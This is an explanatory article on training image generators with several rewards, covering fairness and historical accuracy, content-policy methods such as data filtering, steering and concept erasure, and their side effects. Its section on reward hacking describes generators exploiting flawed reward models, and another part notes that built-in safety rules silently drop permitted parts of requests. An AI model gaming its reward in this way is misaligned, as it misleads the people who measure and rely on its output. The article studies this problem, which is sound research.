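$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R_1]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[R_k]\ge\tau_k\ \ (k=2,\dots,K),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\delta$$

This suits content policy, because a provider may want at most one violation in a thousand pictures, however attractive the violations are. But someone has to choose the limits $\tau_k$. Smith and colleagues found that many fairness papers name an ideal, such as equal shares, without stating how far a generator may deviate from it.

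When training sets limits that certain rewards must meet, a standard way to enforce them is to raise a reward's weight while the generator misses that reward's limit and lower it once the limit is met. The limits then determine the weights, but each weight still applies to every prompt.

One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. The **Pareto front** is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. On the front, improving one reward means worsening another. Maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards, with positive weights, always gives a point on the front, but it may miss some points where the front curves inwards.

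### Why one weight can fail

In a hypothetical example, an image generator can draw a uniform or a varied group of people. Users want a varied group when they ask for CEOs and a historically accurate one when they ask for the Founding Fathers. One reward model scores fidelity (how well the picture fits the prompt and the facts), and another scores diversity. Fidelity has weight 1 and diversity has weight $w$.

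| Prompt and cast | Fidelity | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, uniform | 1 | 0 | $1$ |
| CEOs, varied | 0.8 | 1 | $0.8+w$ |
| Founding Fathers, uniform | 1 | 0 | $1$ |
| Founding Fathers, varied | 0.9 | 1 | $0.9+w$ |

The images of varied CEOs lose 0.2 points, perhaps because the fidelity model has learned a stereotype of CEOs. The images of varied founders lose only 0.1 because the model barely detects the historical error.

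The images of varied CEOs score higher only if $0.8+w>1$, so $w$ must be above 0.2. The images of accurate founders score higher only if $0.9+w<1$, so $w$ must be below 0.1, and no weight meets both conditions. If $w$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the generator learns to draw uniform CEOs and varied founders, which is wrong for both prompts.

Setting a limit on average fidelity does not help either. These are the averages over the two prompts:

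| CEOs | Founding Fathers | Average fidelity | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 1.00 | 0 |
| Varied | Uniform | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Uniform | Varied | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Varied | Varied | 0.85 | 1 |

The outcome users want, in the second row, is not on the Pareto front because the third row has the same diversity and higher fidelity. Yet the outcome in the third row is wrong for both prompts. Any method that uses only these averages will rank it above the second.

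The solution is to switch off the diversity reward when the prompt fixes who should appear:

$$R(x,c)=R_{\text{fid}}(x,c)+g(c)\,w\,R_{\text{div}}(x,c)$$

The switch $g(c)$ is 1 for "CEOs" and 0 for "the Founding Fathers". With $w=0.5$, varied images of CEOs score higher than uniform ones (1.3 against 1), and accurate images of the founders score higher than varied ones (1 against 0.9). Any $w$ above 0.2 gives the same rankings.

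The drift penalty makes the change gradual. In theory, the best generator for a total reward $R$ draws each picture with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{R(x,c)/\beta}$. Suppose the original generator draws a varied cast 1% of the time for both prompts, and $\beta$ is 0.05. With $w=0.5$ and no switch, that share rises to 80% for the CEO prompt and 97% for the founders prompt, so the historical prompt gets a varied cast more often than the open one. With the switch, the share for the founders prompt falls to about 0.1%.

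A better fidelity model would also solve the problem. If pictures of varied founders scored 0.3 for fidelity, any diversity weight between 0.2 and 0.7 would work without a switch. The switch is useful because it may be easier to recognise that a prompt has a fixed cast than to judge every picture of that cast correctly. But the switch acts only during training, so the finished generator might still draw a varied cast for an obscure historical group unlike any in the training data.

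### Preference pairs and Pareto selection

Diffusion-DPO, an influential early method by Wallace and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. As the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, it trains the generator directly on pairs in which people preferred one picture to the other, and adjusts each step of noise removal. For a picture $x$ with added noise, let $\Delta_\theta(x)$ be the generator's squared error in predicting the noise minus the frozen original's error. In simplified form, the loss for a preferred picture $x^w$ and a rejected one $x^l$ is

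$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta_\theta(x^w)-\Delta_\theta(x^l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the generator's predictions improve more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one. The comparison with the original serves as the drift penalty.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO improved the image generator SDXL on several preference scores. On one set of prompts, its ImageReward score rose from 0.511 to 0.758, while a separate aesthetic score stayed at 5.989. The method is simple, but each vote between two pictures combines every aim into one choice. If a voter picks the better-looking of two pictures of the Founding Fathers without noticing that it includes a man who wasn't one of them,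 that vote trains the generator to repeat the error.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parrot*, used four separate rewards, for aesthetics, human preference, the picture's emotional tone and match to the prompt. They trained only on the pictures in each batch that no other picture dominated, meaning that no other picture scored at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. This replaced setting weights by hand. They also trained the generator jointly with a network that expands prompts.

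*POCA* (2026) applies a similar idea to pictures that contain text, where legible lettering can conflict with an attractive design. For each prompt, it identifies the pictures that no other picture dominates and the clearly poor ones. The pictures in between do not affect training.

Pareto selection avoids choosing weights, but it does not solve the Founding Fathers example. The accurate cast scores 1 for fidelity and 0 for diversity, and the varied cast scores 0.9 and 1. Each scores higher on one measure, so both count as good examples. The method can discard a picture that is worse in every respect, but it still counts diversity for this prompt, where diversity is irrelevant.

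### Reinforcement learning for flow models

Many newer generators use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. In training, the system mixes a picture $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the direction $x_1-x_0$. To generate a picture, the system starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in reverse.

Reinforcement learning requires trying variations to find which ones score well, but the generator always produces the same picture from the same starting noise. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding fresh noise at every drawing step, with a correction term that keeps the overall distribution of pictures unchanged.

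Their method draws a group of $G$ pictures for each prompt and compares each picture's reward with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages $\hat{A}_i$ are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that led to the better pictures more likely and the others less likely, with a cap on the size of each update. The drift penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the directions that the trained and original networks predict.

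Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately for three tasks. In the composition task, the generator had to draw the right objects, in the right number, colours and positions. The counting reward was $1-|N_{\text{drawn}}-N_{\text{asked}}|/N_{\text{asked}}$, so three giraffes instead of four would earn 0.75. In the text task, the reward depended on how many characters on a sign were wrong. The third task used PickScore, a model of human preferences.

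| Training | Task score | Image quality (DeQA) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% composition, 59% text | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Composition, no drift penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 4.93 |
| Composition, with drift penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 5.25 |
| Text, no drift penalty | 93% | 3.66 | 5.13 |
| Text, with drift penalty | 92% | 4.06 | 5.32 |

The composition score was 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. Some of the skill carried over to pictures with more objects. After training on pictures of two to four objects, the generator drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

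The drift penalty barely hurt results on either task and prevented most of the loss of image quality. In the preference task, quality held up without the penalty, but the model produced nearly identical pictures in one style from different starting noise. A generator with that fault would draw much the same doctor every time. The penalty prevented this but made training longer.

Keeping the model close to the original also preserves the original's faults. If the original almost always draws white people, the drift penalty makes that harder to change. None of the three tasks rewarded historical accuracy or variety in the people shown. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes an image model trained with reinforcement learning that largely follows Flow-GRPO but combines several rewards, including aesthetics and how well the image matches the prompt.

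### Fair-GRPO: a reward for varied people

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, adapted this kind of training to diversity and called the method Fair-GRPO. The generator draws 20 pictures for a prompt, and classifiers estimate each person's sex, age group and ethnicity. If $N_k$ of the $N$ pictures belong to group $k$, each of them earns about

$$r_k=\log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k}$$

If the pictures show 16 men and four women, each picture of a woman gets a reward of $\log 4=1.39$ and each picture of a man gets $-1.39$. With ten of each, every picture gets zero. When an attribute has more than two groups, the method subtracts the average reward so that an even split still gives zero. It limits each reward to between −5 and 5 and adds the three with equal weights.

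Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 10,000 prompts for portraits of people. They measured how evenly its pictures were spread over the groups, both for neutral prompts and for prompts with one of nine trait words, such as "aggressive" or "professional". Their overall score combines the neutral result with a near-worst result among the nine words, so a generator balanced only for "a person" cannot score well. The score rose from 0.521 to 0.677, and from 0.655 to 0.788 on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both models also matched their prompts slightly better.

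The results for individual words were less consistent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the published entropy scores imply these shares for the less common sex:

| Word in the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "aggressive" | 0.5% | 9% |
| "intelligent" | 2.5% | 9% |
| "successful" | 8% | 5.5% |
| "professional" | 27% | 21% |

Pictures of "aggressive" people remained very one-sided, and two words became less balanced than before. The range of ethnicities for "professional" did improve considerably.

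Fair-GRPO sums only the three diversity rewards, so only the drift penalty helps preserve match to the prompt and historical accuracy. If the training prompts included "the Founding Fathers", and the generator drew 19 pictures of men and one of a woman, the picture of the woman would receive a reward of $\log 19=2.94$ and each of the others a penalty of the same size. Training would reward such rare mistakes more strongly if the generator were more accurate.

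The training prompts did not include such groups, so any harm would have to come from a general tendency to vary the people in pictures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this happens. To check that the generator kept its other abilities, they compared pictures for five everyday prompts, including ones for a park, a café and vegetables.

Their appendix contains a possible remedy. It replaces equal shares with any target share $p_k$:

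$$r_k=\log\frac{N p_k}{N_k}$$

For a prompt about the Founding Fathers, the target would be 100% men, and a picture of a woman would receive a large penalty. For doctors, the target could be half women, or women's share of doctors in a particular country. Setting a target is more flexible than using an on/off switch, but the paper reports no results for unequal targets, and someone still has to supply the right target for each prompt.

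### Balancing the updates or merging the models

A weighted sum can work badly even without historical prompts. In *MARBLE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards: three general scores for preference and prompt match, one for composition and one for text. Most pictures are informative about only some of these rewards. A picture of a cat, for example, doesn't show how well the model renders text. When Zhao and colleagues added up the rewards, the update worked against at least one of them in 80% of the small batches they measured.

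MARBLE instead calculates a separate update direction, or gradient, for each reward. It scales these to equal length, giving $\hat{g}_1,\dots,\hat{g}_K$, and finds the weights that make their average as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\hat{g}_k\Big\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_k\ge0,\ \ \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

With two rewards, the solution is the midpoint of the two gradients. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the midpoint's component along each is $(1+\cos\varphi)/2$. Unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, this component is positive, so a small enough step along the midpoint improves both rewards.

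| | Composition | Text | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 |
| Weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 |
| One reward set after another | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 |
| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 |

The weighted sum lowered two of the rewards it was supposed to raise. MARBLE raised all five, though CLIPScore, a measure of prompt match, barely changed. Training in stages did better on two of the scores, but developers had to set the order and length of the stages by hand. MARBLE recalculates its weights only every ten steps, so it ran at 97% of the speed of the weighted sum.

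This balancing would not fix the Founding Fathers example, because MARBLE also rescales each reward across the pictures for each prompt. Suppose half the pictures for each prompt show a uniform cast and half a varied one. The fidelity scores of 1 and 0.8 for CEOs become +1 and −1, and so do the scores of 1 and 0.9 for the founders. The diversity scores become −1 and +1 for both prompts. The two prompts then have identical scores, so any balance between the rewards has the same effect on both.

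Developers can also train a separate model for each reward and merge them afterwards. If the two models start from the same original, with trained parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, a merged model has

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\theta_1+\lambda\theta_2$$

*Rewarded soups* (2023) tested this on an image generator with 2.2 billion parameters and two reward models that score aesthetics, one of them trained partly on manga. For each reward model, the researchers kept the higher-scoring half of 10,000 generated pictures and trained 10% of the generator's parameters on them. Varying $\lambda$ gave a better range of compromises between the two rewards than training on both together.

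Merging lets a provider choose the balance between aims after training. In principle, a system could set $\lambda$ for each request, using one value for "a doctor" and another for "the Founding Fathers". The experiment did not test this. It balanced two aesthetic scores, and a poor balance between those does less harm than one between diversity and historical accuracy.

The models can also stay separate and all contribute to each step of image generation. In *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026), this scored higher than merging the models on both prompt match and aesthetics, for most weightings of the two aims. The test used only prompts about colour and an old model, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

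### How generators exploit reward models

A reward model is an imperfect measure of what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, while the pictures move further from what people want. The varied founders in the example are a case of reward hacking, because the generator gains a full point for diversity and loses only 0.1 for an error that most users would consider serious.

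Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small image model Janus-Pro on different rewards. A human-preference reward produced oversaturated colours and less accurate objects. An object-detector reward produced simple scenes centred on easily recognised objects. With every reward, the model generated distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and objects that merged into each other. Combining the preference and detector rewards made training more stable, but these faults remained.

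To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one good and one visibly flawed, and checked which picture each reward model scored higher. The preference model HPS scored the good picture higher in only 108 pairs, little better than chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward, the best existing model, reached 68% accuracy with ties counted as half correct. Training on such scores does little to teach the generator to draw hands properly.

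They then used about 200 labelled pictures to refine a written instruction for a vision-language model to check whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. The resulting reward, ArtifactReward, scored the picture without such flaws higher 80% of the time. Adding it to HPS in training raised realism on a separate benchmark from 0.452 to 0.576, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.612 to 0.547. Some of the earlier aesthetic gain may have come from the features that made the pictures look unreal.

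More rewards help only if they are reliable. *Strong Reward Only* found that using several reward models does not by itself stop the image model from exploiting them. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) identifies another cause of this exploitation, which is training towards a single target when the highest achievable scores differ.

### A reward that applies only to some prompts

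The strongest of the 2026 methods uses a switch like the one in the Founding Fathers example, though not for diversity. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, combined three rewards with equal weights:

- **Human preference.** They trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from two unnamed generators. They also ran each experiment with the publicly available PickScore instead.
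- **Requested content.** A language model turned 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is present. A second model answered them for each picture.
- **Unwanted additions.** Another 26,000 questions checked that the picture did not contain things the user would not want.

The third reward can do harm if it applies to every prompt. Someone who asks for an Impressionist country road, for example, will probably not object if the image includes flowers. A language model therefore labelled each training prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the reward applied only to strict prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's labels, and they agreed with the model on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time.

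The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the trained version of the open generator FLUX.2-dev to the original.

| Rewards used in training | With Arena's preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Also unwanted additions, on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Also unwanted additions, on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
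| Merged with a second model trained against exploits | 66.0% | 62.6% |

Training on requested content alone gave only 36.6%. With PickScore, penalising additions on every prompt was worse than never penalising them, and the switch recovered the loss. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the switch still raised the rate from 49.9% to 61.1% with PickScore, but it added less than one percentage point with Arena's model.

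Ban and colleagues also examined 205 failures of the model trained with the switch. They found two recurring exploits: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photographic realism in pictures that were supposed to look like drawings. For a second model, they added detectors for both. If a detector fires on a prompt where the fault matters, the picture loses any positive preference reward:

$$\bar{z}=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

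Here $z$ is the normalised preference reward, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. When a detector finds a fault, a reward of $z=1.2$ drops to 0, while a reward of $z=-0.5$ stays at $-0.5$. A picture without the fault gets no extra reward, so the generator cannot raise its score just by passing the detector. When the researchers instead added a reward for passing the detectors, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with Arena's preference model and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

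The second model was no better overall than the first, but it failed on mostly different prompts. The two clearly lost to the original on 204 and 234 of the 1,000 test prompts, with only 92 prompts in common. Averaging their trained parameters produced the merged model in the last row.

These win rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of five saved versions for each method and reported its score on the same 1,000 prompts they used to pick it. They also did only one training run per method. Votes from real users on Arena are better evidence. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the switch and to 1,202 after merging. Under the usual rating formula, that 69-point gain means the merged model would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Most of the researchers work for Arena, and the preference model was trained on earlier Arena votes,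 so the gain may be smaller with other users.

The switch in this work adds a penalty when the prompt is strict, whereas the switch in the example removes a reward when the prompt is fixed. Either could solve the example. With a diversity weight of 0.3 and an extra penalty of 0.5 for varied founders, varied CEOs score 1.1 against 1 and are preferred, while varied founders score 0.7 against 1 and are not.

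But "strict" describes how literally to take a whole prompt, while "fixed" describes one attribute. "The Founding Fathers" leaves the scene, poses and style unspecified, so a classifier might reasonably label it "neutral" or "open", and the penalty would then not apply to who is shown. The training data also left out very short, underspecified prompts, which would have included many requests like "a doctor", and prompts about obscure named subjects, which would have included many little-known historical groups. The results are therefore weak evidence for how the method would handle either kind.

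### Does any method train on intent, historical accuracy and policy together?

None of the methods examined here trains a model for user intent, historical accuracy and content policy at once. Flow-GRPO, MARBLE and Ban and colleagues' method reward prompt match or human preference, both partial measures of user intent. Fair-GRPO rewards diversity. None of them has a separate reward for historical accuracy or enforces a provider's content policy.

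*VisionReward* (2024) comes closest to including content policy among the training aims. It reports that training SDXL with its multi-part reward model improved scores for composition, quality, fidelity and safety. But a general safety score can't stand in for a specific content policy, because if the score penalised every swastika, training would make some historical pictures that the policy permits less accurate.

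Commercial providers may already combine more aims in training than they disclose. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, and presumably also trained the system to follow prompts. OpenAI has not described the rewards it used or how it weighed them.

Ban and colleagues' checklists offer a plausible way to add historical accuracy. A language model with access to reliable sources could write questions about what a prompt implies, such as whether everyone in a picture of the Founding Fathers is a white man or whether the flag shown existed in the year depicted. The answers could also determine when to switch off a diversity reward. A veto would suit clear policy violations, because it would prevent a high score for beauty from offsetting them.

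The main obstacle is the judge's accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' test of factual pictures, Gemini missed about a fifth of the errors that people found. Suppose a generator made 100 errors, and training with such a judge as the reward removed all 80 that the judge could detect. The generator would then get a perfect accuracy score while still making 20 errors. Training might make the undetected errors more common if they raised another score, as showing a varied group of founders would raise a diversity score.

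## What else changes when content rules are built into the model?

A provider can build its content policy into the image generator by filtering the training data, steering each picture away from forbidden subjects, or changing the trained network. Built-in rules matter most for open models, which people run on their own computers without the provider's filters. All three methods also affect pictures that the policy allows. When a separate filter wrongly blocks a request, it produces an error message. A generator with a built-in rule usually draws something anyway, so the user may not notice that part of the request is missing from the picture.

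### How filtering the data removed women

Before training DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI removed pictures of graphic violence and sexual content from the training data. It set its classifiers to catch nearly every such picture, even though that meant many false alarms, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not violate the content policy.

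OpenAI checked the effect by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with and without the filters. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced images of almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data might show women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

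That difference is smaller than the change in the pictures of CEOs. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have made up 48% of their combined uses afterwards. The filters may have removed many more pictures of women from some categories than from others, or the generator may have amplified a small imbalance, as strong guidance can.

OpenAI repaired the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To find the weights without listing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, and set the weight of picture $x$ to

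$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier assigns a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture gets a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$. OpenAI kept the classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories and not learn exactly what the filters removed.

With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" changed by only about 1%, in opposite directions. After further training with the weights, the filtered generator also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples. Caption words are only an indirect measure, though, and OpenAI did not report how many men and women the repaired generator drew. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made the filters for its next generator less selective, which increased the training data and reduced the bias against drawing women.

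Reweighting cannot restore a kind of picture that the filters removed completely. Suppose they removed 60% of all war pictures, including nearly every one with visible casualties. The weights would make each remaining war picture count about 2.4 times. War would then appear in training about as often as before, but mostly as parades and portraits.

### Steering away from forbidden subjects

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, left the network unchanged and altered the guidance formula. Ordinary guidance pushes each prediction towards the prompt $y$. Their version also pushes it away from a written list $S$ of forbidden subjects:

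$$\bar{\epsilon}=\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon(x_t\mid y)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)-\gamma_t\big]$$

$$\gamma_t=\mu\,\big[\epsilon(x_t\mid S)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]+s_m\nu_t$$

The safety term $\gamma_t$ points towards the list, so subtracting it moves the picture away. The term $s_m\nu_t$ adds momentum from earlier steps. The factor $\mu$ takes a separate value for each number in the prediction:

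$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\big(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon(x_t\mid y)-\epsilon(x_t\mid S)|\big) & \text{if }\epsilon(x_t\mid y)-\epsilon(x_t\mid S)<\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_S$ sets the strength, and a lower threshold $\lambda$ leaves more of the picture unchanged. (The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but it describes a factor capped at 1, which requires a minimum.) At the weakest of four settings, the safety term starts only after 15 drawing steps, when the composition already exists. At the strongest, it starts immediately.

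The list has 20 entries, including violence, suffering, blood, nudity and weapons. Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on 4,703 prompts from real users that were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. Steering reduced the share of such pictures from 39% to 29% at the weakest setting and to 9% at the strongest, which is close to the detectors' false-alarm rate.

For harmless prompts, they measured the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) and asked people to compare pictures with and without steering.

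| Setting | Distance from real pictures | Quality rated equal or better | Prompt match rated equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.43 | – | – |
| Weak | 15.81 | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Medium | 16.90 | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Strong | 18.28 | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Maximum | 18.76 | 63.6% | 60.6% |

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people slightly preferred the steered pictures, but these percentages include ties. At the maximum setting, 36.4% preferred the original's quality, so more people preferred the steered version only if fewer than 27.2% called it a tie. The results do suggest that most people saw no loss of quality on ordinary prompts.

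Steering also reduced one demographic bias. When the researchers gave Stable Diffusion the word "body" with each of 50 nationalities, more than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35%. With strong steering, the figures fell to 12% for Japan and 9% on average.

Steering works only if the generator has learned what the forbidden subjects look like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such pictures from the training data. Yet steering reduced the nationality bias more on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual material, than on the older version. A moderate filter evidently still lets the generator learn enough for steering to work.

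### What erasing a concept does to its neighbours

Concept erasure changes the network so that a prompt for a forbidden subject produces something else. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, demonstrate this by turning cats into dogs. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\text{cat})-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t\mid\text{dog})\big\|^2+\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t\mid c)\big\|^2$$

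where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator in training, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $c$ is a prompt about something else. The second term protects other subjects, but training can cover only a sample of them. A tiger shares many features with a cat, so a change aimed at one can easily damage the other.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage for five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. A classifier checked whether pictures still showed subjects related to the erased one.

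| Relation | Example | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | Erase "cat", draw a tiger | 85% | 64–83% |
| Similar artistic style | Erase Van Gogh, imitate Cézanne | 69% | 23–61% |
| Common pair | Erase "sun", draw the moon | 89% | 58–86% |

UCE, the method at the top of each range, did the least damage partly because it erased the least. In the tests with similar-looking subjects, the classifier still detected the erased subject in 42% of UCE's pictures, compared with 8% for another method, Receler, which did much more harm to related artists' styles.

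Removing subjects from the generator also worsened prompt match and image quality. On prompts about subjects that were not meant to be removed, a question-based score for prompt match fell from 77.6 to between 67.9 and 74.3 for the three methods tested. After "cat" was removed, pictures of similar animals became more distorted, and their score for freedom from distortion fell from 88 to between 72 and 75. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also tended to prefer the quality of the original generator's pictures.

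When Amara and colleagues added related subjects such as tigers to the set that training protected, the model retained those subjects better, but some distortions remained and training erased the target concept less completely. A developer who wants to remove graphic violence but keep battle scenes would probably face the same trade-off.

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) found even larger losses when they tested six methods on everyday objects. The share of pictures that correctly showed subjects meant to be preserved fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and the subjects closest to the erased one were affected most. Erasure can occasionally damage unrelated subjects too. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing the dog breed "English Springer" mainly harmed related subjects but also affected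 oboes and bell cotes, the small structures that hold church bells.

### Why some tests show no damage

Many papers on safety methods report little or no harm to permitted pictures because they rely on two broad scores, the Fréchet inception distance and CLIPScore, which roughly measures how well a picture matches its prompt. A picture of two red vases can score well on both even if the user asked for three blue ones.

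In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) therefore tested images for specific details. TIFA uses more than 25,000 questions about pictures made from about 4,000 prompts, and GenEval checks objects, colours and counts. All the methods in the table were designed to suppress sexual content in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Sexual prompts that still gave nudity | TIFA | GenEval |
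|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 34.3% | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 20.8% | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 6.0% | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE | 6.3% | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| DES | 1.2% | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| SAGE, their own method | 1.2% | 75.4 | 59.8 |

RECE and MACE suppressed about the same amount of sexual content, but the TIFA score for prompt faithfulness fell by 2% with RECE and 18% with MACE. The choice of method can therefore matter more than how much content it suppresses. Safe Latent Diffusion did little harm overall, but its success rate at drawing two requested objects together fell from 34.9% to 25.8%.

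DES improved the Fréchet inception distance from 17.23 to 16.23 and still got more details wrong. It even lost 13 points on questions about food, which has no obvious connection with nudity. DES works by retraining the text encoder, and Yousaf and colleagues found that this squeezed the encoded prompts closer together. They measured the spread of $B$ prompts as

$$\mathcal{S}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar{z}\rVert^2$$

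where $z_i$ is an encoded prompt and $\bar{z}$ is the average. Under DES, the spread fell to 80% of its original value overall and 68% for food. If "two apples" and "three apples" end up with nearly the same encoding, the generator has less information for telling them apart.

SAGE adds two penalties to DES, one for shrinking the spread and one for changing which prompts resemble each other. The spread penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, which is better evidence that the shrinking caused the errors than a correlation across a few categories would be. The similarity penalty alone raised TIFA to 76.0, almost the original score.

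Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Zheng and colleagues also tested Z-Image, a newer open generator, and found that the damage depended heavily on how much they tried to remove. The original model scored 61.2 on GenEval. An adaptation of ESD, an older erasure method, lowered the score to 54.1 when used to remove only sexual content, and to 14.5 when used to remove seven categories, including violence, hate and illegal activity.

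That second version produced the fewest unsafe pictures, 1.3% compared with 12.2% for the original, largely because it no longer followed prompts. OPSD-Erase cut unsafe pictures to 4.1% and kept a GenEval score of 55.2. Zheng and colleagues had to adapt the competing method to Z-Image themselves, so a better adaptation might have done less damage. OPSD-Erase still lost six points on prompts that did not ask for erased content.

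### Training on safe and unsafe pairs

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, used preference training instead of erasing subjects one at a time. A language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part while changing as little else as possible. The image generator made images from both versions.

Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss twice for each pair. If $x^S$ and $x^U$ are the safe and unsafe pictures, and $p^S$ and $p^U$ are their prompts, the total is

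$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S\succ x^U\mid p^U)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S\succ x^U\mid p^S)$$

The first term trains the generator to produce the safe picture for an unsafe prompt, and the second trains it to keep following safe prompts. Liu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for each of seven categories, such as violence, and merged the sets into one.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 51% to 7% on Liu and colleagues' own test prompts and from 36% to 11% on prompts by real users. For harmless captions, the Fréchet inception distance rose only from 69.8 to 71.0, and CLIPScore fell from 33.5 to 32.3. The distance rose more on the larger SDXL, from 68.9 to 75.2. Liu and colleagues say the method does not harm pictures made from safe prompts, but they rely on the same two broad scores that did not show the damage from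 DES.

They also tried a plain black picture as the preferred answer to unsafe prompts, which is closer to a refusal. This raised the distance for harmless captions to 85.4 and left 21% of the test pictures inappropriate. The paired safe pictures worked better because they differed from the unsafe ones mainly in the harmful part. But training on these pairs also teaches the generator to leave out part of a request without notifying the user, so someone who asks for a wounded soldier may get a healthy one.

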